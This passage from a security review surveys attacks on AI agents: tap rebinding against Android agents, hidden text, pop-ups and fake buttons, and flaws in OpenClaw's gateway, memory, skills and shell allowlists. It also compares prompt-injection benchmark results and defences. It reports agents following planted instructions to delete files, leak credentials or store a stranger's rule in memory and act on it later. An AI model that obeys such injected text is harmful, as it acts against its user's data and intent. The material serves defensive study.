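The attacker needs to know where the target button will be and roughly how fast the agent works. Qian and colleagues assume the attacker measures both in advance on a similar phone. The malicious app also needs to avoid switching apps while the user is watching. Qian and colleagues suggest it could wait until the taps are unnaturally regular or the phone is perfectly still, but they don't test how reliably this would work.

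### What the rebinding study found

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, mobile-use, AppAgent, MobiAgent and AutoGLM. They added their attack to an existing open-source app and tried to make each agent complete 15 tasks in other apps. Eight tasks, including sending a text message and taking a photo, needed only one redirected tap. The other seven, such as making a purchase or deleting all files, needed several.

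In tests of five agents, which did not include AppAgent, the average window ranged from 4.18 seconds for AutoGLM to 15.43 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3. Each agent performed three tasks ten times. The window's length was fairly stable for each agent, so an attacker can plan the switch without seeing when the agent takes its screenshot.

Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents, but some full tasks failed because some apps ask for confirmation after the first tap. AutoGLM, for example, pressed the button to uninstall an app but didn't complete the removal. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun could be made to complete all 15 tasks, and the other agents at least ten. Qian and colleagues report whether each full task worked, but not how many times they tried it.

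Longer attacks exploit the agent's attempts to correct itself. After a redirected tap, the agent captures the screen again, notices that it is in the wrong app and returns to the notes app. The notes app then shows a new button in the same position as the next button the attacker wants pressed in the target app. Android usually keeps the target app as the agent left it, so the attack can continue. Three of the five agents in this test always returned to the malicious app. Mobile-use and AutoGLM did so in only 45.7 percent of cases, because they preferred the Back button, which doesn't always lead to the previous app.

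For agents that use the Back button, the malicious app can post a notification over it, and tapping the notification reopens the app. This variant requires the user to grant one permission, for notifications. On the test phone, the notification also covered the button for deleting files, so the attack on that task failed with MobiAgent and AutoGLM. Qian and colleagues chose target apps they knew would keep their state, so an attacker targeting a particular app may succeed less often.

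Confirmation dialogs stopped most attacks when the notes app had shown an unrelated screen beforehand. The agents then accepted a dialog about deleting files in 1 of 60 trials. Qian and colleagues next had the notes app display a message that its cache was full and that the agent should delete cached files. This made the dialog look like the next step of a sensible task, and the agents accepted it in 34 of 60 trials. The rate ranged from three in ten for Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent to ten in ten for AutoGLM. The paper's claim of an increase from 0 to 100 percent therefore describes the best case for the attacker.

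The message about the cache is an injection by the definition used earlier, because it comes from a third party and leads the agent to delete files that the user never asked it to delete. Qian and colleagues distinguish this technique from indirect prompt injection because it leaves the user's goal in place. A filter for suspicious text might detect the message that gets the agent through the dialog, but it has nothing to detect when the attacker redirects a single tap.

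One redirected tap sometimes led an agent to take several more harmful steps. When the malicious app opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often completed the remaining steps and switched on the app's accessibility service. Qian and colleagues don't report how frequently this happened. If it is common, an app that starts with almost no permissions could gain the one it needs to imitate login screens and record typing.

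Malware scanners offered little protection. None of the 67 engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the app. Two other services noted that it could open the messaging app, and one of them also marked its request for notifications as dangerous. Many legitimate apps do both, so a scanner that blocked such behaviour would block them too.

### How a safety delay can widen the window

A developer might make an agent pause before each tap or have a second model review the tap first. If this adds *D* seconds after the screenshot, the window in which a malicious app can switch grows from *W* to *W* + *D*. A three-second review would extend AutoGLM's window from 4.18 to 7.18 seconds. The reviewing model can't detect the switch if it checks only the agent's original screenshot.

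Qian and colleagues conclude that safety delays make the attack more reliable, but they didn't test this by varying the delay. Their reasoning holds as long as the agent doesn't check the screen again before tapping. The extra time may not help the attacker much, since the shortest measured window was already long enough for all the single-tap attacks. It would matter more with a faster agent or a target app that takes several seconds to open.

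Restricting an agent to certain apps can also backfire. When Qian and colleagues tried this, the agent treated being in the target app as a mistake and returned to the malicious app by the shortest route, which made the next step of the attack easier. The restriction affected what the agent did only after its tap had already landed in the target app.

### Fixes

Wu and colleagues tested a set of defences on Mobile-Agent-v2. They tied each action more closely to the elements in the tree and on the screen, compared on-screen text more strictly with the user's request, and had the agent check the screen again before acting. Invisible windows and pop-ups each succeeded in ten of ten trials without the defences and in none with them. Successes fell from nine to two for fake buttons, and from ten to two for instructions displayed on the screen.

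These results are encouraging but limited. Wu and colleagues introduced the changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. They also don't report how the changes affected speed or ordinary tasks, or whether an attacker who knew about them could get around them.

Checking the screen again just before tapping gives a malicious app less time to switch which app is in front, but it doesn't rule out the attack. If the agent checks the screen and taps 50 milliseconds later, the malicious app has to make the switch within those 50 milliseconds, without knowing when they begin. To rule out the attack, Android would have to check the target and deliver the tap as one operation, for example by accepting the tap only if the app that the agent observed is still in front. Qian and colleagues identify a cause of the problem, which is that a tap isn't tied to its intended app, but they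 don't propose a specific countermeasure.

Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the app in front before and after each action, and keeping a list of the apps that each task should involve. A check after the action is too late to stop a purchase or a message. The list would help if the agent's software used it to block a wrong tap just before sending the tap. Under the restriction in the rebinding study, by contrast, the agent responded only after the wrong app had received the tap.

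Some of the channel flaws have simpler fixes that already work against these particular attacks in existing agents. MobA avoids altered files by sending screenshots directly, AppAgent avoids broadcasts, and Open-AutoGLM encodes text before it reaches the computer's shell. Zhang and colleagues also recommend limiting broadcasts to a named recipient. They didn't modify any agent to test their recommendations. None of the five agents has all of these protections.

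Hidden content is harder to defend against. An agent could increase a screenshot's contrast to reveal or wash out faint text, but Zhang and colleagues expect this to give only partial protection. It could also black out the corners, but they consider this a workaround. They see no complete solution to fake login screens without a change to Android, because Android gives these agents no reliable way to verify that a window is genuine.

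Deivasigamani and colleagues propose countering hidden text in the accessibility tree by recording which app supplied each piece of text and whether the user can see it. An agent could then treat a label missing from the screenshot as suspicious, though it would need to allow for legitimate labels, since developers often describe icons in words that appear only in the tree. They also suggest a check whenever the agent moves to an app that the task doesn't seem to need, such as the settings while it is summarising a document. They tested neither proposal.

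### Manufacturers' own agents

Most of this evidence comes from open-source frameworks. Zhang and colleagues excluded manufacturers' agents, and neither Qian and colleagues nor Deivasigamani and colleagues tested any. A built-in agent doesn't depend on ADB, so it doesn't need to save screenshots in shared storage or broadcast what it types. It may still have a delay between reading the screen and tapping.

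The study by Wu and colleagues includes some direct evidence from 2025. Of the four anonymous commercial products it tested, Agent-A and Agent-B are the most likely to be device manufacturers' own agents, because they can inject taps at a low level. However, the paper's results section describes all four as system-level agents. Agent-A and Agent-B both resisted invisible windows, fake buttons and on-screen instructions in every trial. Pop-ups diverted Agent-B every time but never diverted Agent-A.

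Wu and colleagues think these agents may have resisted planted instructions because they followed fixed rules and relied less on a language model. The rules also had a drawback, since extra elements in the accessibility tree disrupted both agents in all ten trials. Giving the model more freedom may make an agent better at unfamiliar tasks but also easier to mislead.

All four commercial agents had weaknesses in how they opened other apps. They used deep links to go straight to a particular page, and a malicious app could register for the same links and receive them instead. In the tests, this revealed the user's searches in a food delivery app and the start and destination of a journey in a map app. All four agents also opened a forged app that used the real app's internal name. This second attack is harder to carry out because Wu and colleagues first had to replace the real app with the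 forgery.

Two manufacturers acknowledged the findings, but Wu and colleagues don't say what the manufacturers fixed. Some of the attacks might not work on newer designs. Gemini's virtual window, for example, could block several of them if other apps can't draw in it or change what it shows, but none of the four studies tested it.

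## Add-ons, memory and gateways of always-on agents

Most of the agents described so far start when the user gives them a task and stop when they finish it. An always-on agent keeps running in the background, waiting for chat messages, scheduled jobs and events from other services. OpenClaw, the program that sent a journalist's fake bank statement to an unknown address, is the best-documented example. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and settled on its present name on 29 January 2026. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early March it had more stars on GitHub than any other software project.

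An always-on agent gives attackers more time and more ways in. It accepts commands over a network connection that other people may be able to reach, and it can read incoming mail while the user is asleep. It also keeps notes between conversations, so an instruction planted in a message can take effect long after the user has deleted that message. OpenClaw works mostly through shell commands, files and online services, so the evidence about it applies less directly to agents that operate a screen.

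### One message through OpenClaw

Suppose OpenClaw runs on the user's laptop at home, and the user sends it a Telegram message from work: "File today's invoices."

1. The gateway, a server program at the centre of OpenClaw, receives the message and decides whether the sender may give commands. A new sender needs a pairing code. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that these codes expire after an hour and that each channel can have only three requests waiting.
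2. OpenClaw assembles the model's context from the message, the recent conversation and two memory files. `SOUL.md` describes how the agent should behave, and `MEMORY.md` holds what it has learned. Both are plain text.
3. The model looks through the descriptions of its installed skills and picks one that sorts invoices. A skill consists of a script and a text file, `SKILL.md`, that explains how to use it, according to *VeriGrey* (2026).
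4. The model requests a shell command that runs the script. OpenClaw may ask the user to approve it first. The command then runs with all the rights of the user's account.
5. The agent replies on Telegram. The gateway records the command in a log, and the agent may add a note to `MEMORY.md`.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides this path into eight stages and describes a way each can fail. The documented attacks are mostly on the gateway, memory, skills and shell.

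### Commands from the wrong party

The gateway has to establish who sent each message, and it has often relied on weak evidence. An advisory published by GitLab describes a version that recognised approved Telegram users by username. A stranger can register a username that its owner has given up, whereas Telegram's numeric IDs are permanent. With one Slack setting, anyone who could send the agent a direct message could run privileged commands. OpenClaw also accepted automatic notices as coming from the phone service Telnyx without checking that Telnyx had sent them. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26319 in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenClaw patched it and five others in February 2026.

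OpenClaw's control page, which runs in the user's browser, took the gateway's address from the link that opened it and sent the user's login token there without checking the address. A malicious link could therefore send the token to an attacker, who could use it to switch off safety controls and run commands. The flaw was disclosed on 3 February 2026 and fixed in version 2026.1.29, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) identifies it as CVE-2026-25253.

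The second attack, which the company Oasis Security found and named ClawJacked, needed only a visit to a malicious website. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes how a script on the page connected to the gateway on the visitor's computer and guessed passwords until one worked, because the gateway did not limit guesses from the same machine. The script then registered as a trusted device, which the gateway approved automatically because the connection was local. OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, on 26 February, less than 24 hours after learning of the flaw. Some papers, including *ASTELD*, use the name ClawJacked for the earlier token theft.

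The gateway treated local connections as coming from the owner. But the browser is on the same computer and runs code from every site the user visits, so a website could use it as a confused deputy to connect to the gateway. Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't prevent either attack, and many owners left it exposed anyway. Li, Shu and colleagues cite a count of about 500,000 reachable instances in late March, while Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives about half that number.

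### Instructions that stay in memory

Memory poisoning means planting an instruction in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. Suppose the stranger's email says that the office sends a copy of every invoice to an auditor at an outside address. The agent has nothing to file that day, but it saves the "rule" as a note about how the office works. A week later, the user asks it to file some new invoices. OpenClaw loads the note, and the agent sends copies to the outside address. A filter that examined only that day's request and mail would find nothing wrong.

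This is hard to detect because OpenClaw's memory doesn't record where a note came from. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw stores web pages, the user's commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A skill can also write to the memory directly.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned memory with two conversations. In the first, the user asked the agent to process a document containing short settings, such as "include secrets: true", which the agent could save in its notes. The researchers then restarted the gateway, which cleared the conversation but left the files. In the second, the user asked for an ordinary review of the project's configuration, and an agent that had saved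 the settings might print passwords in full.

An agent can also save secrets to its memory when nobody has planted anything there. In another test, a user asked the agent to investigate a connection problem and save the key findings. The agent included the database password, which then appeared in later conversations.

Log files can also serve as memory, because OpenClaw reads its own logs when it troubleshoots. Until version 2026.2.13, released on 14 February 2026, outsiders could write text into the log by sending requests to an exposed gateway. According to The Hacker News, Eye Security expected this to let attackers influence the agent's troubleshooting but not to give them immediate control.

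### Skills that bring hostile text or code

A malicious skill can attack through its written instructions, which work only if the model follows them. It can also include a hostile script for the agent to run. The most dangerous kind contains a plugin, which is code that the gateway loads into its own process. A plugin has all the gateway's rights and can act before the model receives any text.

OpenClaw users share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. *VeriGrey* notes that the second most downloaded skill, Find Skills, lets an agent search the marketplace and install other skills by itself. The agent may therefore install a malicious skill that the user never chose.

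In February 2026 the company Koi Security disclosed a campaign called ClawHavoc, after finding 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on the ClawHub marketplace, or about 12 percent. Later reports raised the total to 1,184. Some of the skills displayed a false error message and told the user to paste in an encoded command, which installed Atomic Stealer, malware that collects browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The false error messages deceived people and didn't depend on the model. Another skill posed as a weather assistant and stole the keys that OpenClaw used to reach online services. Li, Shu and colleagues, who collected these reports, put the size of ClawHub at more than 40,000 skills by April, so the 12 percent may not hold for the whole marketplace. The totals don't show how many people installed the malicious skills.

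### Commands that the shell reads differently

OpenClaw can check a shell command against a list of permitted programs before running it. This protects the user only if the command runs no programs other than those checked. For example, `sort`, which puts lines of text in order, has an option, `--compress-program`, that starts a second program. An owner who added `sort` to the list could therefore also allow a program that wasn't on it. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-22169 and notes that the default settings weren't affected.

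In CVE-2026-28460, an attacker could get a command past the list by using characters that continue it on the next line. CVE-2026-29607 involved the "allow always" button and wrappers, which are programs used to start other programs. OpenClaw remembered the user's approval of the wrapper but not of the command inside it, so an attacker could change that command without triggering a new approval request. The NixOS security tracker lists a related flaw, involving a wrapper called `flock`, in OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.9.

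Passing a program's name and arguments separately, without a shell, would prevent the confusion over continued lines. It wouldn't help with `sort` or the wrappers, which start another program themselves, so a check has to account for what each permitted program can do.

Attackers can also exploit the delay between a security check and the action it approves. CVE-2026-44112, which the company Cyera disclosed in April 2026, let an attacker redirect a file after OpenClaw's sandbox had checked its destination but before the file was written. Clawspiral gives the vulnerability a severity of 9.6 out of 10 and reports that the maintainers have fixed it.

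### Bugs and obedience

Most of the gateway and shell flaws are ordinary bugs. A developer can define the correct behavior, fix the code and test that the attack no longer works. But when an agent saves a stranger's instruction to memory and follows it a week later, there may be no faulty code to fix, because the software stored and loaded the instruction as designed.

A patch can still limit what a misled model can do. Before version 2026.4.23, such a model could write unsafe settings into the gateway's configuration, a flaw that CraftedSignal lists as CVE-2026-45006. Removing that ability doesn't make the model harder to mislead. The log flaw also combined a software flaw with a model that could be misled. The patch stopped outsiders from writing to the log, but the agent could still obey hostile text that reached it another way.

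*How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the project's own account, counts 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Some of the invalid reports amounted to "plugins execute code", which plugins are supposed to do. By that standard, an agent that obeys a stranger's email using only the tools its owner gave it may not have a vulnerability. The standard is reasonable for deciding what to patch, but it makes the number of published advisories a poor measure of the user's risk.

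### The computer-systems study

Niu and colleagues compared always-on agents to computers. They likened skills to applications, plugins to extensions loaded into a running program, and the model's context to memory that every program can read and write. They then looked for protections that computers have and agents lack, and built a benchmark of 406 tasks in 24 attack categories. The table groups the categories by the part of the agent they exploit and gives the average attack success rate over five models.

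| Target | Attack categories | Tasks | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and plugins | 5: hidden collection of credentials, backdoor in memory, false claim of approval, malicious plugin, malicious script | 100 | 68% | 25% |
| Stored state | 4: instruction saved from a document, memory file edited directly, credentials saved to memory, weakened settings | 60 | 56% | 45% |
| Data leaving the agent | 10: chains of Google tools, disclosure framed as routine work, spillover between tasks, combined attacks, automatic triggers, sharing between agents, plain-text credentials, logs, incoming Google content, outgoing Google content | 146 | 43% | 31% |
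| Instructions in documents | 5: changed decision, changed action, changed target, false condition, secrets added to a reply | 100 | 54% | 45% |

SeClaw is a version of OpenClaw with added defences, including a sandbox and checks on skills, memory and output. The researchers also tested NemoClaw, which runs the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. Each task ran in a fresh container with fake credentials, and a program judged the results without using a language model. It searched nine places where the credentials might turn up, such as replies, logs and outgoing messages. For attacks that placed instructions in documents, it checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

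| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, regardless of the model, and never on SeClaw, which can't load plugins from skills. SeClaw also lacks the settings that six of the tasks tried to change. These missing features rule out 26 attacks, or 6.4 percent of the benchmark. Their absence accounts for roughly all of SeClaw's improvement with Gemini 3 Flash, but only a small part with GPT-5.4.

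Claude Opus 4.6's total barely changed on SeClaw, but its rates in some categories changed a lot. Its rate fell from 54 to 18 percent for skills and plugins, but rose from 10 to 32 percent for stored state and from 8 to 17 percent for data leaving the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of obeying instructions in documents rose from 58 to 71 percent. Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw's tools have required fields, which models fill with real credentials they would otherwise have left out. This could explain leaks, but most of the document tests involve no credentials.

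SeClaw's memory protection lowered the average success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by only one percentage point. The researchers didn't switch defences on and off one at a time, so this comparison is between whole systems that also differ in other ways.

Some models resisted hostile text better than others. When a skill falsely claimed that an earlier security audit had authorised it to display credentials, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the trick and refused, while GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash complied. When the user asked it to run a malicious script that came with a skill, however, Opus 4.6 did so in 16 of 20 tasks on NemoClaw, compared with 8 for GPT-5.4.

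Some of the cases counted as attacks involve no attacker. In one category, the user asks to see everything in a project's configuration, and the agent fails if it shows the passwords. Showing them may be careless, but it is what the user requested. The overall percentages therefore don't measure how often an outsider would succeed. They also come from OpenClaw's March 2026 version and from models that have since been replaced.

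### What the project has changed

OpenClaw's maintainers have fixed individual bugs, tightened the lists of permitted commands and moved features from the core program into plugins. The move to plugins means each user runs less code, but in the version that Niu and colleagues tested, a plugin had the gateway's full rights. OpenClaw also introduced references that stand in for passwords and keys, keeping the real values out of prompts and logs. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 stores these secrets unencrypted and that its new sandbox is off by default.

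ClawHub now scans skills for suspicious content, but the scanner makes many mistakes. According to OpenClaw, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

The security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high in severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 contain the fixes. Several of the vulnerabilities were like the shell flaws, in which OpenClaw checked one thing and then did another. In others, permissions didn't carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next.

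OpenClaw's maintainers and its critics also disagree about how people should use it. In the February 2026 paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers described two weeks of attacks on six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger objects that they had disabled the guardrails and given the agents broad shell access without a sandbox. He says OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. That rule covers only the people who give the agent commands, and an agent with one user still reads email from strangers.

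## How often injection succeeds, and how far training and filters help

The stranger's email harms the user only if the agent acts on it. In published tests, agents did so anywhere from zero to 100 percent of the time. The rate depends partly on the model and its safeguards, and partly on what the researchers chose to count.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated scoring rule. Suppose the stranger tells the agent to forward last month's invoice, and the agent starts an email to the outside address but fails to attach the file. Some researchers would exclude this case because they count only completed harm, which better indicates the damage an agent would do today. Others would include it because the agent tried to obey, and their measure suggests what might happen if the agent became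 more skilful without becoming more cautious.

Researchers also have to decide which runs to include, because the agent may never open the email. Over all runs,

*P*(success) = *P*(agent meets the planted text) × *P*(success once it has met the text).

An agent that can't navigate the mail program's menus may never reach the planted text, so its injection success rate can be low even if it wouldn't resist the injection. To avoid this problem, some researchers start each test with the planted text already on the screen.

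The success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A fixed attacker uses the same wording every time, while an adaptive attacker changes it after a failure or designs it to beat a particular defence. If the attacker gets several attempts at the same scenario, researchers can report the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the second measure the "break rate".

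### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 63 percent in 100, and about 95 percent in 300. Sending another email costs the attacker almost nothing, so a defence that stops 99 percent of attempts may not protect the user for long.

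Attempts are rarely independent, though. An attack might always work in one of 100 test scenarios and never in the others. Trying it once per scenario would succeed 1 percent of the time, as before, but trying it 100 times per scenario would still break only that one. When some scenarios are easier to break than others, the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating the same kind of attempt.

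Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, those figures would have been about 38 percent and 99 percent.

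The success rate after many attempts matters to an attacker who wants one particular person's invoices. An attacker who will take anyone's can instead send one email to each of 10,000 people who use the same agent. If each email has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the attacker can expect about 100 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Planted web content that damages the computer

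*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a virtual Ubuntu computer connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In each test, the user asked the agent to install software, change a setting or set up a project, using instructions from one of these sites. The attacker had left a message there claiming that the agent first had to do something else, such as delete a system folder. The attacker could write only where an ordinary visitor could, such as in a forum comment.

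The benchmark combines nine user goals with 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or specific and the attacker's instruction can be in ordinary language or code, for a total of 864 cases. In the main experiment, Liao and colleagues started the agent at the planted message, ran each case three times, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. A program checked whether the harm had occurred, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had attempted it.

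| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Operator, if the user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, if its checks stop the attack | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the gap between attempted and completed attacks is still informative. No agent stole a file through the forum or the file-sharing site, although most of them often tried. Stealing a file meant finding it, copying its contents and posting them elsewhere, whereas an agent could delete a folder with one command. Liao and colleagues inferred that more capable agents would complete more of the attacks they attempted.

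A later test of newer models used 50 of the most vulnerable cases and, unlike the earlier test, required the agents to find the planted message themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attacker's goal in 50 percent of the cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83 percent. Opus 4.5 was easier to attack because it was better at finding its way to the message, which it failed to reach in only two cases, compared with 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

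The attack success rate fell back to 50 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This model detected the attack and kept to the user's task in 25 of the 50 cases, whereas Opus 4.5 had detected only three. These rates don't measure everyday risk, because Liao and colleagues chose the cases in which earlier agents did worst.

### Instructions in full view

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against injected instructions that a person looking at the screen would easily notice. Its 306 test pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, where the attacker's text appears in a pop-up, and Messenger and an email program, where it appears in a message. About 72 percent of the cases require an agent with access to the whole computer, and the rest need only a browser.

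The computer cases tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to files and a shell. The figures below are averages over three runs. Three language models voted on each result, and their verdicts matched human labels in 98 percent of checks for attempts and 95 percent for completed attacks.

| Site | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: attempted | Completed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attempted | Completed |
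|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6% | 4.4% | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 17.8% | 12.2% | 59.4% | 36.7% |
| BBC News | 1.1% | 0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Messenger | 53.9% | 51.3% | 59.0% | 46.2% |
| Email | 46.2% | 44.9% | 38.5% | 37.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always ignored the pop-ups on BBC News but obeyed about half of the Messenger attacks, so its average over all five sites would be a poor estimate of the risk on any one of them. One explanation is that agents are more likely to follow an instruction that resembles their task, because it seems less unusual. Cao and colleagues tested this in the email program with a browser agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 97 percent of cases when the user asked for replies to emails, but in 17 percent when the user asked for a summary.

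Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's safeguards with making its computer-use agents harder to attack than unprotected browser agents, but their figures only partly support this. On the Amazon pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed every attack as a browser agent and 32 percent as a computer-use agent. But on Messenger, it completed 17 percent as a browser agent and 46 percent as a computer-use agent. The two kinds of agent also faced different cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

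### Newer models at the command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models, including several from 2026. The benchmark isn't specific to screen control. Its agents work through a shell, without screenshots, and run one command per turn. The 40 tasks include fixing errors, organising files and deploying software. The attacker's instructions can be in file names, file contents, settings, archives or command output.

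The researchers devised 56 attacks and ran each one on the tasks where it could plausibly appear, in 26,220 total runs without added defences. The average attack success rate was 19.6 percent when a language model judged the results and 15.4 percent when programs checked for evidence such as altered credentials or attacker-controlled changes to a project.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview followed the attacker most often, in 41.9 percent of runs by the judge's count. GPT-5 did so in 26.3 percent, often because it treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so a completed task did not mean that the agent had ignored the attacker. GPT-5.4 followed the attacker in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4 percent.

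Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 percent, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that it resists injection. The programs also found evidence of harm in 11.4 percent of its runs. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, tended to miss compromised runs that human reviewers caught, so the 19.6 percent average may be too low.

The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4 percent worked again. These products offer structured tools instead of a bare shell, which may have helped. But an attack that worked once can fail on a second try by chance, so the drop probably overstates the benefit of the products' design.

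### How a scoring error inflated one rate

Some published rates are wrong because of mistakes in the tests. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an unnamed benchmark for agents that call tools to handle email, files and a database. Of the benchmark's 43 planted instructions, 39 never reached the agent, but the software raised no error and counted all of them as attacks.

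The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a receipt to a supplier, and a planted instruction tells it to email an invoice to a stranger. If the agent sends only the receipt, the attack has failed, but this rule counts it as successful because the agent used the email tool. Shaw's corrected rule also checks the details of the call, such as the recipient. When Shaw applied both rules to the same 258 recorded runs, the attack success rate fell from 21.7 percent (56 runs) to 1.2 percent (3 runs).

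The correction overturns conclusions drawn from that benchmark. The original benchmark gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 62.8 percent. In Shaw's version, the model encountered the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. Shaw also changed the test cases, so this comparison is less direct than the one between scoring rules.

The audit's 1.2 percent success rate pools 258 runs across two models, including runs with defences switched on, so it doesn't show that injection succeeds that rarely. Without defences, GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed one of the 43 attacks, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.4 and 12.1 percent. The attacks were also fixed, and Shaw says none of the results should be read as evidence of robustness.

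The main *RedTeamCUA* results avoid both errors because each case starts at the planted message and a program checks whether the harm occurred. A scorer for an agent that operates a screen could easily make a similar mistake. If it recorded only a click on "send", it would count both the user's reply and the stranger's invoice as successful attacks.

### Training a model to disregard planted instructions

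Developers can try to make the model more resistant to injection by training it on tasks whose data contains planted instructions, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following them. This requires no extra program to inspect each message, and the model can learn to recognise injections whose wording is not on any list.

Training changes how likely a model is to obey injected instructions but doesn't prevent it from treating data as instructions. Meta SecAlign, a freely available model trained to prioritize trusted instructions over untrusted data, still followed the attacker's instructions in about half of the 50 high-risk *RedTeamCUA* cases, a rate similar to that of Opus 4.6.

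Training can also make a model ignore too many instructions. A model rewarded just for ignoring instructions in files would learn to ignore a supplier's guide even when the user asks it to follow the guide.

### Marking untrusted text

The agent's software can indicate which text the model should distrust, for example by putting markers around everything that comes from a file or by adding a standing instruction to treat tool results as information only. Nguyen and colleagues compared several such methods on five models, using the attacks and tasks where agents were most vulnerable.

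| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Standing instruction to ignore planted commands | 14.3% |
| Markers showing the source of each observation | about 26% |
| Paraphrasing the text before the agent reads it | about 42% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

The standing instruction worked best on average, but its effect on ordinary work varied by model. Under attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed more of its tasks with the instruction than without it, while Gemma 3 12B completed fewer. Paraphrasing made two models slightly easier to attack. A paraphrase can remove unusual wording but still preserve the attacker's request.

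Warnings have been less effective for agents that operate a screen. In *RedTeamCUA*, attack success in the high-risk cases stayed near 50 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Operator with every action approved, despite a standing instruction to look for injections and keep to the user's request. In *VPI-Bench*, a defensive instruction lowered attack success for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others. The models and attacks differed from those in *INFUSE*, so the results don't show that warnings worked less well because the agents operated a screen.

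Still, markers are harder to use on a screen, because a whole screenshot gets a single label. To mark only the stranger's message, software would have to know where it appears in the screenshot, and even then the message might imitate the mail program.

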